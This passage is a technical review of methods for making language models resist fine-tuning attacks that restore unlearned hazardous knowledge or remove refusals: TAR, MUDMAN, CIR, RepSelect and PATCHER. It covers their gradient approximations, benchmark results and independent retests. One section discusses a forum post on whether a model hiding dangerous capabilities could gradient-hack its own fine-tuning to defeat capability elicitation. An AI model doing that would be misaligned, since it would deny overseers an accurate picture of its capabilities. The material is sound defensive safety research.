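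Cross-entropy could have failed because of the loss itself or because of the approximate gradient. A simple example suggests the loss was at fault. Suppose the attack loss has curvature 1 along a single weight, the learning rate is 0.1, and the outer loss is the negated attack loss. The attacker's gradient shrinks by a tenth at each step, and so does the defender's. If the defender samples every fourth step of a 64-step attack, the first four of the 16 samples supply 82% of the total first-order gradient. The exact hypergradient would multiply each sample by a further $0.9^t$, because the starting point matters less as the attack goes on. In this example, that would raise the first four samples' share to 97% and concentrate the defender's training even more on the early steps.

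The cap does not solve this, because once the loss in the early steps exceeds the cap, those steps contribute no gradient. Only the weak gradients from later steps are left to counter the retain loss.

Entropy avoids the problem because its gradient need not vanish when the attack succeeds. Once the model has learned to predict biology text, it is near a minimum of cross-entropy, but its entropy is still well below the maximum, so a change in the weights can still raise it. The late steps of the attack therefore give the defender a usable signal. The first-order approximation tends to be least accurate at those steps, however, since the outer loss still has a gradient in directions where the attack has converged. TAR got better results after switching to entropy, which probably gave it a stronger signal but a less accurate gradient.

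This is good evidence that the loss mattered, but it does not rule out the first-order approximation as another cause. Unlike the one-weight example, a large network has flat directions in which a change survives the attack, and an exact hypergradient might have found some of them even with negated cross-entropy. Tamirisa and colleagues compared the losses within TAR, using the first-order approximation for both. Running each loss with an exact hypergradient as well would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the approximation.

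### Results on Llama 3

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. Each attack lasted 500 steps, and the results are averages over three runs per attack. General accuracy is the score on MMLU questions outside the hazardous domain, and guessing gives 25% on both benchmarks.

| Domain | Model | General accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (average) |
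|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | Undefended | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

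In biology, the undefended model scores 45.5 points above guessing. The attacks bring RMU back to 88% of that margin and TAR to 22%. TAR also does much worse on general questions, where it loses 30% of the undefended model's margin. The results in chemistry and cybersecurity look even better but are less informative, because the undefended model's margin there is only about half as large.

Averaging across attacks makes TAR look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Twenty of the 26 biology attacks fine-tune on the same collection of text with different settings. TAR failed against the two attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains small added components instead of the model's own weights. If two attacks brought accuracy back to 65% and the other 24 left it at 32.7%, the average would still be only 35.2%.

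In an appendix experiment, Tamirisa and colleagues trained models with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then fine-tuned each for 1,000 steps. The longer the simulated attack, the longer the real attacker's loss stayed high. Each added step can increase the error from dropping the attack Jacobian, but in this range the benefit of a longer attack outweighed any extra error. In a second experiment, reducing the weight of the outer loss from 4 to 1 raised general accuracy from 54.7% to 62.5% but weakened the defense, with biology accuracy after attack rising from 35.2% to 39.9%.

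Without random mapping, the model's biology accuracy fell from 47.3% before the attacks to 35.5% afterwards, even though the attacks fine-tuned it mostly on biology text. The attacks must have damaged the model, since it still showed this knowledge beforehand. Tamirisa and colleagues report a similar effect for the full method. Where TAR keeps WMDP accuracy low after an attack, accuracy on general questions is low too. They consider this acceptable because the attacker is the one left with a damaged model, but they warn that ordinary users could ruin their own models if their data happened to contain forget-set material.

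Fine-tuning on unrelated text worked normally. Training TAR's biology model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The learning rate was a tenth of the lower rate the simulated attackers used, so the test does not show how the model responds to heavier legitimate training.

TAR can also help a model keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. In this version, the simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful replies, and the outer loss trains it to still prefer refusals afterward. The effect was small, with attempts to elicit harmful replies after fine-tuning succeeding 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model. Before fine-tuning, these attempts succeeded more often against TAR's model (31.4%) than against the undefended one (14.7%).

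### Retests and revised models

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They then found a fault in the training data and another in the tests, and in the published version they reported resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps.

The training fault was that the instruction-following part of the retain set contained a lot of forget-set material, so training preserved some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced the problem in October 2024 in *tamper-resistance*, the method's public code repository, and released a retrained biology model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had independently found a symptom of the fault. The original model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions in the standard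 format, but over 45% when they presented the same questions as chat messages. The retrained model does not have this weakness.

The original tests were flawed because their attacks used fine-tuning data in orders that also occurred in training. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on the retrained model, five times each, changing only the random seed. The published results fell within the range they observed, but the most successful run of each attack raised biology accuracy above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and found the cause of the flaw, a software library that had replaced their random seeds with a default. After the correction, TAR resisted nearly all their attacks for 500 steps regardless of data order, but its resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order.

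Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the retrained model on the retain set alone largely restored its biology accuracy, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that TAR removes knowledge. Some of the retain set concerns biology, so it may have helped a little. But TAR had already trained on the same text without raising the score, which suggests that most of the recovered knowledge was still in the weights.

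When TAR stopped an attack, they found that the attacker's gradients became extremely large within the first few steps and the loss jumped. They suspect this led to large unintended changes that broke the model. Fine-tuning that avoided this early instability recovered the knowledge much more reliably. If they are right, TAR mostly makes the model difficult to fine-tune, which would also explain why failed attacks damage general ability and why a model without random mapping gets worse at biology. It could also explain why, in the comparison of outer losses, maximising entropy kept the attacker's loss high for all 64 simulated steps. It may have made the first few steps so destructive that 64 were too few for the model to recover.

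General accuracy on MMLU understates the damage to the released model, because a model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test even if it can no longer write coherent text. Qi and colleagues tested the retrained biology model more broadly.

| Benchmark | Undefended | TAR, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
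| BBH (reasoning problems) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 21.1% |

The model often produced nonsense on these tests and gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied with more harmful requests than before (18.8% on one benchmark, up from 4.3%), perhaps because the new training had weakened its tendency to refuse.

The comparisons by Che and colleagues and by Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that TAR's model had lost much of its general ability. Che and colleagues found that TAR resisted relearning best of the eight methods they tested, but their fine-tuning runs were much shorter than the 64 steps that TAR simulates, whereas Qi and colleagues ran theirs for 1,000 steps. Che's and Qi's results are compatible if TAR delays relearning without preventing it.

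### Do resistant weights exist?

A 2026 forum post, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, cites TAR's failure as evidence that a model would struggle to make itself resistant to fine-tuning. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to measure its capabilities in case it is hiding dangerous ones. A model that wanted to keep hiding them might try to influence its own training so that this fine-tuning fails, which is a form of gradient hacking. TAR searches directly for weights that resist fine-tuning, with full control over the data and the optimiser, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning undo it. The post concludes that either no such weights exist or TAR cannot find them. A model that can act only through its outputs and internal activations has fewer options than TAR's designers, so the task should be hard for it too.

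One of the two possibilities must be true, but TAR's failure does not show which. Random noise resists fine-tuning too, so the claim that no resistant weights exist is plausible only for weights that also keep the model useful, and only for a given attacker's budget. The post mentions evidence against even this narrower claim, which is that models whose developers filtered hazardous text out of the original training data resist fine-tuning for much longer than TAR does. So useful weights more resistant than TAR's exist, at least for those models, although 750 outer steps from Llama 3 might never reach anything comparable.

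A biased gradient is one reason TAR could fail to find suitable weights even when they exist. Suppose a model has two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both starting at 0, and an attack resets $\theta_1$ to 0 and leaves $\theta_2$ unchanged. The model counts as resistant if its weights sum to at least 1.2 after the attack, and as useful if the retain loss $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$ is at most 2 before it. The weights $(0, 1.3)$ satisfy both conditions.

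When a defender maximises the sum of the attacked weights with the first-order approximation, the outer gradient is the same for both weights, so every update raises both equally. At $(1, 1)$ the retain loss reaches its limit, and the sum after the attack is only 1. Changing the coefficient on the retain loss doesn't help, because it affects how far the defender moves along the diagonal but not the direction. The exact hypergradient is zero for the first weight, so a defender who used it would raise only the second and reach 1.2 at a retain loss of 1.44. Someone who saw only the first-order result might wrongly conclude that resistance and usefulness are incompatible.

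TAR's results are consistent with this explanation. The model lost much of its general ability in exchange for resistance that did not last, as in the defender example. The early instability also makes the first-order approximation suspect. The attacker's steps go downhill, so a loss that jumps upwards after the first few steps must curve sharply near the released weights. Sharp curvature makes the attack Jacobian differ from the identity, so TAR seems to have moved the model into a region where the approximation is poor.

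But other explanations have more direct support. Training against longer simulated attacks made the model resist for longer, which suggests that 64 steps were too few. Adding one more kind of attacker to the training halved the success of similar attacks, and changing the order of the data was enough to make the defence fail at 1,000 steps. Errors like these come from simulating too short an attack or the wrong attacker, and an exact hypergradient for the same simulated attack would not fix them. The outer loss may also be at fault, since it rewards high entropy after 64 steps, whether the model has lost the knowledge or only broken early in the attack.

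Tamirisa and colleagues did not compare the first-order gradient with the exact hypergradient at equal general ability, though this would be feasible on a model the size of BERT-tiny. A similar comparison is missing for MLAC. If the exact hypergradient gave clearly better resistance, TAR's failure would be partly due to the first-order approximation, and the forum post's argument would be much weaker. If it gave no improvement, the approximation would be an unlikely cause of failure in that setting, but resistant weights might still exist. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* itself acknowledges that current methods for tamper resistance might not be very good.

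## MUDMAN (2025): a single attacker trained alongside the model

TAR freezes the main model while each simulated attacker runs. MUDMAN (Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking and Normalization), which Sondej and colleagues published in June 2025, trains the model and one attacker together, so its gradient is an even rougher approximation of the hypergradient than TAR's. In tests on small models, MUDMAN still resisted relearning better than a simplified version of TAR, mostly because it filters out updates that would damage the model. Sondej and colleagues also propose that simulated attackers help by exposing hidden knowledge. If so, an accurate hypergradient may matter less than the theory suggests.

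### The single loop

The simulated attacker is a copy that the defender forks from the main model once every set number of loops. Between forks, the copy keeps what it has learned. Let $\theta$ be the main model's weights, $\phi$ the copy's weights, and $a$ a running average of retain gradients. Each loop runs as follows:

1. Draw one batch from the retain set and one from the forget set.
2. Compute the gradient of the retain loss at $\theta$ and mix it into the average: $a \leftarrow \mu a + (1-\mu)\nabla L_{\text{ret}}(\theta)$.
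3. Move $\theta$ a small step against $a$.
4. Fine-tune the copy for one step on the forget batch.
5. Compute the outer gradient $g = \nabla L_{\text{out}}(\phi)$ on the same forget batch.
6. Divide $g$ by its length.
7. Set to zero every entry of $g$ whose sign differs from that of the matching entry of $a$.
8. Move $\theta$ a step of size $\beta$ against what remains of $g$.

Most of the experiments use the negated prediction loss as the outer loss, so the outer gradient is the copy's training gradient with its sign reversed. Each batch therefore pushes the copy and the main model in opposite directions. For the WMDP test, Sondej and colleagues maximised entropy instead, as TAR does, because it worked better there.

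Using one batch for both the attack and the outer gradient looks risky, since Nichol and colleagues found that shared examples weaken first-order meta-learning. The published code partly avoids this problem by computing the activations for a batch once, before the copy trains on it, and reusing them for the outer gradient. Reusing them also saves time, and a whole loop takes only five forward or backward passes.

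Sondej and colleagues train only the first weight matrix of each feed-forward block, or the gating matrix in models that have one. These matrices determine which neurons are active. Changing the attention queries and keys or the second feed-forward matrix damaged general performance more and contributed little to unlearning. Training fewer matrices also saves memory, because the defender stores a copy, a gradient and a running average only for the matrices that change.

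### Disruption masking on four weights

Step 7 is disruption masking, the paper's main contribution. Both $a$ and $g$ are gradients of losses that the defender wants to lower. If their entries for a weight have the same sign, a small change to that weight can lower both losses. If the signs differ, lowering the outer loss would raise the retain loss, so MUDMAN does not change the weight. TAR makes the change anyway and relies on retain training to repair the damage. Sondej and colleagues argue that pretraining has already brought the weights close to their best values, so repairing damage takes a lot of computation.

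Suppose a model has four weights, the outer gradient is $g = (4, 8, 4, -2)$, and $\beta = 0.01$. The length of $g$ is 10.

| Weight | Average retain gradient | Outer gradient after normalisation | Same sign? | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.4 | Yes | −0.004 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.8 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.4 | Yes | −0.004 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.2 | Yes | +0.002 |

If $a$ is an accurate retain gradient, this step lowers the retain loss by about 0.0012. Without the mask, the second weight would change by −0.008 and the retain loss would rise by about 0.0012. But the masked step has only 36% of the full step's effect on the outer loss.

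The third weight shows why MUDMAN averages the retain gradients. Suppose the latest retain batch gave this weight a gradient of −0.5, which by itself would have blocked the change. With $\mu = 0.9$ and an earlier average of 0.1, the new average is still positive at 0.04, so this one unusual batch does not block the change.

A gentler filter, borrowed from a continual-learning method called A-GEM, subtracts from $g$ its component along $a$. In the example, this would leave the retain loss unchanged to first order and keep 89% of the effect on the outer loss. However, Sondej, Yang and Windys (2025) report in *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a forum post about the project, that masking worked better in practice. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) suggests a reason. The measured retain gradient is only a noisy estimate, so a step perpendicular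 to it can still harm what the model should retain. Its method, SAGO, also compares signs weight by weight and uses the forget gradient only where the two tasks agree.

### A first-order gradient that is also stale

MUDMAN applies the copy's outer gradient directly to the main model, which drops the attack Jacobian just as TAR does. MUDMAN's copy also started from an earlier version of the main model's weights, which introduces an error that TAR avoids by starting every simulated attack from the current weights.

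Let $\theta_s$ be the weights at the last fork. A fresh copy that started from the current weights $\theta$ and took the same number of steps would have an outer gradient $g'$ and an exact hypergradient $h = J^\top g'$, where $J$ is its attack Jacobian. The error in MUDMAN's gradient, before normalisation and masking, is then

$$g - h = (g - g') + (g' - h).$$

The term $g' - h$ is the error from dropping the Jacobian, and $g - g'$ is the error from staleness. If the main model has moved only a little since the fork,

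$$g - g' \approx -H_{\text{out}}\, J\, (\theta - \theta_s),$$

where $H_{\text{out}}$ is the Hessian of the outer loss at the copy. The two errors therefore tend to affect different directions. If an attack erases shifts in some direction, an old copy and a fresh one end up in nearly the same place, so staleness does little harm but dropping the Jacobian does a lot. If the attack leaves shifts intact, dropping the Jacobian is harmless, but the old copy misses everything the defender has changed since the fork.

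Suppose the attack leaves a single weight $\phi$ unchanged and the outer loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi - 1)^2$. The main model and the copy both start at 0, and in each loop the defender subtracts 0.1 times the outer gradient from the main model's weight. With a fresh copy in each loop, the gradient would shrink as the weight approached 1, and the weight would settle there. The stale copy stays at 0, so its gradient is always −1, and the main model reaches 1 after ten loops and 2 after twenty. At 2, the outer loss for a fresh attacker is as high as it was at the start.

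More frequent forks would limit this error, but they would also shorten the simulated attack, because the copy takes one step per loop. TAR's attack can be long without becoming stale. Still, Sondej and colleagues found in early experiments that alternating between the copy and the main model worked better than a separate inner loop. They also found that training one attacker for a long time worked better than training several briefly.

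MUDMAN tested several ways to keep the copy up to date. One applies every update of the main model to the copy as well. This would remove the staleness if the attack Jacobian were the identity, as the first-order approximation assumes. Another, called adversary decay, moves the copy slightly towards the main model in every loop. Removing adversary decay badly hurt results in one experiment on Python code, but the method was unreliable across datasets, and the final algorithm leaves it out. The main ablation study used adversary decay, so its results come from a version whose copy is more up to date than the one in the published algorithm.

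The mask also changes the direction of the update. In the four-weight example, the masked gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original. In practice, signs agree for about half the weights, so the mask would substantially change the direction of even an exact hypergradient.

### The dormant-circuit hypothesis

Sondej and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary unlearning leaves circuits dormant. If so, a simulated attacker can help without predicting the real attack. A neuron that is silent on the forget set contributes nothing to the output there, so backpropagation gives its outgoing weights no gradient. With a ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input, the incoming weights get no gradient either. Unlearning then stalls with the connections intact. The attacker is a copy of the model in which the circuit is reactivated, so it can be used to find which weights to change in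 the main model.

On this reading, the first-order gradient is useful because it locates knowledge, so it does not have to capture how a change in the starting weights would alter the attack. The copy and the main model began with the same weights, so a circuit should occupy the same place in both unless they drift far apart. Staleness would then matter only after a long time, and the missing Jacobian might not matter.

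One difficulty with this hypothesis is that the attacker also relies on backpropagation, so fine-tuning should be unable to directly revive a circuit that gets no gradient. Sondej and colleagues use the same argument to explain why the first feed-forward matrices are good targets. Once a neuron is inactive, its weights cannot change, which prevents relearning. Both claims can be true if fine-tuning revives circuits indirectly, by repairing earlier parts of the network that feed them. Many neurons may also be only nearly inactive, so that they still receive a small gradient.

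A side experiment in MUDMAN supports the idea that locating knowledge is enough. It dropped the copy, summed the forget-set gradients at the original weights, and kept applying this fixed gradient through the mask. This worked about as well as the full method at first, but the gradient later became outdated. The early success probably didn't come from approximating the hypergradient well. Near the original weights, the model already has the knowledge, so an attack succeeds from almost any starting point and the exact hypergradient should be small.

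Sondej and colleagues also tried to deprive the attacker of gradients, for example by adjusting weights so that the backward signals through a layer cancelled out. These methods did worse than plain backpropagation. They connect this result with the finding that first-order MAML, which drops the terms describing how the starting weights affect later gradients, does about as well as full MAML. The connection is loose because the adjustments were hand-designed, were tested on a tiny model, and did not compute an exact hypergradient.

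Researchers could also test this hypothesis by comparing the exact and first-order gradients of the same simulated attack, which is the comparison missing for MLAC and TAR. The defender would need to fork a fresh copy of the model for every update and fine-tune it until the knowledge returned. If the attacker helps by predicting where fine-tuning leads, the exact hypergradient should give more resistance. If it helps by locating knowledge, the first-order gradient should do at least as well, because the attack Jacobian shrinks the hypergradient in the directions that fine-tuning resets, and the knowledge may have come back along those directions. The test should be run both with and without the mask, because the mask could hide a difference.

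Sondej and colleagues did not run this comparison either, though their smallest model has 14 million weights, so storing the weights from 60 attack steps would take only about 3.4 gigabytes.

### Experiments on small models

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on pythia-14m, SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B. The first task was to unlearn Python, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. They removed comments from the Python functions so that the model would not also forget English. The second task was to unlearn molecular biology, with general text as the retain set.

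An automated search chose the settings for each method. Each trial ran unlearning, then a fixed relearning attack, then a measurement of the forget loss. The search rejected trials that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. The table converts the paper's counts of forward and backward passes into steps, at five passes per MUDMAN loop and two per fine-tuning step.

| Test | Trials per search | MUDMAN loops per trial | Relearning steps per trial |
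|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-14m | 800 | 60 | 150 |
| SmolLM-135M | 500 | 60 | 150 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 500 | 24 | 60 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WMDP biology | 300 | 96 | 120 |

MUDMAN beat the adapted TAR in every setup. Sondej and colleagues report a 40% improvement but do not define what the percentage measures. Removing the mask caused by far the largest drop in performance, and the mask accounts for most of the advantage over TAR. Meta-learning and normalisation usually helped, but in some setups the method did better without one of them, though not significantly.

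Normalisation could have a large effect. Outer gradients shrink late in training, and dividing them by their length keeps the updates from shrinking too. In a separate search on pythia-14m and Python, the forget loss after relearning was 8.51 with normalisation and 4.80 without. Normalising after the mask instead of before gave 7.60, which differs from 8.51 by less than the margin of error.

Only Llama-3.2-1B scored high enough on the WMDP biology questions to test, with an initial accuracy of about 45%. The same relearning attack on a model without unlearning gave a baseline of 43.5%. The search allowed general accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point. MUDMAN ended with lower WMDP accuracy than both the baseline and the adapted TAR, and meta-learning and normalisation clearly helped in this test. Sondej later called the fall in accuracy underwhelming, and blamed the method's limited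 selectivity and the small overlap between the biology texts and the WMDP questions.

The comparison provides little evidence about TAR's separate inner loop, because Sondej and colleagues put TAR into a single loop to match MUDMAN. They also omitted its initial unlearning stage, which Tamirisa and colleagues had found important for lowering biology accuracy. The adapted TAR is therefore weaker than the published method and has the same kind of stale gradient as MUDMAN, so the gain cannot be attributed to a difference in hypergradient quality.

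The attacks were also mild, using plain gradient descent for 60 to 150 steps, compared with 500 or 1,000 in tests of TAR. The search had tuned each method against the same attack used to measure its success. Sondej and colleagues dropped attacks that trained small added components because the results were too noisy for comparing methods. They acknowledge that testing only supervised fine-tuning is a limitation, and that a test with independent facts, like Deeb and Roger's, would be needed to tell whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

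Roger raised the same concern in a comment on the forum post, asking how much of the resistance came from too little relearning. He also argued that methods of this kind tend to be weak against attacks not used in training. Sondej replied that meta-learning had seemed fairly general in the experiments, but conceded that this had not been checked rigorously.

By contrast, in an appendix experiment on cruelty that used texts about animal abuse as the forget set, masking helped somewhat but meta-learning did not help at all. Sondej and colleagues suggest that cruel tendencies may be shallower than skills and knowledge.

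### Later work by Sondej and colleagues

In the same exchange with Roger, Sondej reported that a new method without meta-learning had cut WMDP accuracy from 40% to 28%, with very little damage and no retain training. Sondej added that the reduction held up well when fine-tuning used independent facts. Sondej and Yang (2025) published a full account that September in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*.

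CIR is based on another explanation of relearning, that unlearning damages general concepts the forget set shares with ordinary text. The attacker's data also contain these concepts, so fine-tuning repairs them and the supposedly removed facts return. For example, the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. This explains why the mask mattered so much in MUDMAN, and it suggests how fine-tuning could reactivate a dormant circuit without acting on it directly.

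It also exposes a weakness of masking individual weights. For each token, the update to a weight matrix is the outer product of the incoming activations and the gradient at the output, so damage affects whole rows and columns. The retain gradient never matches this pattern exactly, so the mask misses some harmful changes. In an example with the capitals of France, Spain and Italy, the damage to the Spanish fact was 33% as large as the intended unlearning when Sondej and Yang masked single weights, and 5% when they removed whole rows and columns. CIR goes further and removes the most common directions in the activations and output gradients before computing the update.

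Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR independently on Llama-3.1-8B. With the loss Sondej and Yang designed for CIR, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions after relearning was 29.7%, compared with 58.8% without CIR. General accuracy was higher with CIR, at 64.8% compared with 58.7%. With RMU's loss, however, CIR lowered accuracy after relearning only from 49.8% to 47.6%. Removing common directions can therefore provide strong resistance to relearning without a simulated attacker, but the benefit depends on the loss.

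*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) also uses a simulated attacker, but in a smaller role. The defender trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for one pass through the forget set. While the adapter is active, the defender adds up the gradients for the main model's weights, weakens their most common directions, and makes a single update. The adapter brings out the unwanted behaviour and is not part of the finished model. The gradient used for the update is first-order but not stale, because the main model's weights do not change until the end.

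Leaving out the adapter made no difference on WMDP, but it lost 14% to 66% of the gain from unlearning on facts about famous people, sycophancy and animal abuse. Sondej and colleagues explain that the models show WMDP knowledge by default, whereas harmful tendencies are mostly suppressed and have to be brought out. This fits the dormant-circuit hypothesis, since a method that performs only one update cannot make knowledge dormant partway through training. It fits less well with the earlier cruelty experiment, which also used animal-abuse texts but found no benefit from meta-learning. The models and methods differed, so the two results do not settle the question.

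The RepSelect experiments also suggest that the details of the simulated attack matter little for locating knowledge. On Llama-3.1-8B, training the adapter changed about half of the 50 strongest gradient directions. Changing the adapter's size or random seed preserved roughly 90% of these directions, and training it four times as long preserved 77% or 78%. Too high a learning rate made the adapter diverge and preserved only 2% to 5%. If those directions determine which knowledge the update removes, a rough attack is good enough as long as the adapter doesn't diverge. These measurements show that the gradient's location is stable, but they don't show that the gradient is close to the exact hypergradient.

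## PATCHER (2026): longer simulated attacks and a bound on gradient error

TAR simulates new 64-step attacks for every update of the model, so making them much longer would take too much computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, which simulates 300 steps but runs the attack only once per thousand updates. The attacker fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests, and the defender tries to keep it refusing. Because PATCHER protects refusals rather than removing knowledge, its results are only indirect evidence about relearning. However, the two-level problem and the first-order gradient are the same as in unlearning. The paper also gives an upper limit on the relative gradient error (the length of the error divided by the length of the exact hypergradient), which the work on MLAC, TAR and MUDMAN does not. This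 limit applies to unlearning too.

### Storing the attack as a vector

Each round of PATCHER starts with a simulated attack. The defender copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for $T = 300$ steps on harmful answers, and subtracts the original weights from the result. The difference is the attack vector,

$$\delta = \phi_T(\theta_0) - \theta_0,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights at the start of the round. The defender then trains the model on safe answers for $k = 1{,}000$ steps, with the loss

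$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta).$$

The first part trains the model to refuse when the attack vector is added to its weights, and the second trains it to refuse with its weights as released. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and training runs for fifteen rounds, with 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence steps in total. Running a new 300-step attack before every defence step would have taken 4.5 million attack steps.

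Since $\delta$ stays constant during a round, the gradient of the first part is $\nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta)$, which is the first-order approximation with an old attack. TAR also treats the attacker's movement as a constant, but only for one update. MUDMAN keeps an old attacker too, but its copy doesn't move when the defender changes the main model. PATCHER's attacked weights move along with the model, so they stay accurate in directions where the attack leaves shifts intact. If the model has moved from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_k$, a new attack would end at about

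$$\theta_k + \delta + (J_T - I)(\theta_k - \theta_0),$$

where $J_T$ is the attack Jacobian. The last term is the error from reusing the vector. Like the error from dropping the Jacobian, it vanishes when $J_T$ is the identity and is large in directions that the attack resets.

An example with one weight shows how the two errors reinforce each other. Suppose any attack resets the weight to 0, and the outer loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi - 1)^2$. The model starts at 0, so the first attack vector is 0, and the defender raises the weight to 1. The next attack resets it to 0, so the attack vector is −1, and the defender raises the weight to 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight would reach 15 after fifteen rounds and the model would be no more resistant, whereas with $\alpha = 0.5$ the second part of the loss keeps the weight below 2.

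Something similar may happen in real models. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 steadily improved PATCHER's resistance, but at $\alpha = 1$ the model sometimes produced incoherent text. At high $\alpha$, the model had also adapted to weights that its users would never run, since its loss on safe answers was much lower with the attack vector added than without it, as in the example.

### The two propositions

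The first proposition covers a defender who runs a new attack for every update but makes it shorter than the real one. Let the simulated attack take $T$ steps and the real one $T' \ge T$ steps, both by plain gradient descent on the same data with learning rate $\eta$. Let $M_{\text{att}}$ be a smoothness constant for the attack loss, meaning that its curvature never exceeds $M_{\text{att}}$ in absolute value near the attack's path, and let $M_{\text{out}}$ be the same for the outer loss. Finally, suppose that between steps $T$ and $T'$ the attacker's gradient is never more than $G$ times as long as the outer gradient. Then, for a small learning rate,

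$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_{\text{att}} T' + M_{\text{out}} G\,(T' - T)\big) + O(\eta^2).$$

The first term comes from dropping the Jacobian and grows with the length of the real attack. The second comes from stopping the simulated attack early and is zero when $T = T'$. A longer simulated attack therefore tightens the bound but cannot bring it below the first term.

The second proposition assumes equal lengths, $T = T'$, and adds the reuse of the vector. After $k$ defence steps,

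$$\sigma \le (1 - \eta M_{\text{att}})^{-T} - 1 + \eta^2 M_{\text{att}} M_{\text{out}}\, T k + O(\eta^3).$$

Reuse appears only in a term with $\eta^2$. PATCHER gives this as the reason a defender can keep an attack vector for many steps.

Neither proposition depends on what the outer loss measures, so both also cover unlearning, though the constant $G$ would differ. If the outer loss is the negated attack loss on the same data, the outer and attack gradients have equal length and $G$ is 1. With PATCHER's loss, a successful defence may make $G$ large, because a model that still refuses after the attack has a low safe loss and probably a small outer gradient at that point, while the attacker's gradient can remain large.

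The proof of the first proposition begins with the chain rule, $h = J_{T'}^\top g$, where $g$ is the outer gradient at the end of the real attack and $h$ is the exact hypergradient. The relative gradient error divides by the length of $h$, so a lemma in the appendix inverts the relation:

$$g - h = \big((J_{T'}^\top)^{-1} - I\big)\, h.$$

Each attack step contributes a factor $I - \eta H_t$. If $\eta M_{\text{att}} < 1$, this factor multiplies a vector's length by at least $1 - \eta M_{\text{att}}$, so its inverse multiplies a vector's length by at most $q = 1/(1 - \eta M_{\text{att}})$. By induction over the steps, the inverse of the whole product differs from the identity by at most $q^{T'} - 1$.

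The rest of the proof bounds the change in the outer gradient between steps $T$ and $T'$. One attack step moves the weights by at most $\eta G$ times the length of the outer gradient, which changes that gradient by at most a fraction $\eta M_{\text{out}} G$. Compounding this over the missing steps and combining it with the lemma gives

$$\sigma \le (1 - \eta M_{\text{att}})^{-T'} (1 - \eta M_{\text{out}} G)^{-(T' - T)} - 1,$$

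and the first proposition is the approximation of this formula for small $\eta$.

For the second proposition, another lemma shows that if the defender recomputed the attack vector, it would change by at most $(1 + \eta M_{\text{att}})^T - 1$ times the distance that the model has moved. When $\eta$ is small, the first factor is proportional to $\eta$. The distance is also proportional to $\eta$, because the model moves in $k$ steps, each $\eta$ times a gradient. The bound is therefore proportional to $\eta^2$.

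### The bound for a 2,000-step attack

The main test attack runs for 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. Even if the simulated attack were just as long, the term from the dropped Jacobian would remain. In the linear form this term is $0.02\,M_{\text{att}}$, which is below 1 only if the smoothness constant $M_{\text{att}}$ is below 50. The full formula requires a constant below about 35. Above these values, the theory does not guarantee that a small step lowers the outer loss.

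The table gives the full bounds at this learning rate, assuming the simulated and real attacks have the same length and both losses have the same smoothness constant.

| Smoothness constant | 300-step attack, new vector | 2,000-step attack, new vector | 2,000-step attack, vector reused for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 0.16 | 1.72 | No bound |
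| 100 | 0.35 | 6.40 | No bound |

In the last column, reuse nearly doubles the bound when the constant is 30, and when the constant is 50, an assumption of the second proposition fails. A term with $\eta^2$ is negligible if $\eta$ shrinks while $T$ and $k$ stay fixed, but in practice $T$ and $k$ are in the hundreds or thousands, so $\eta M T$ and $\eta M k$ may not be small.

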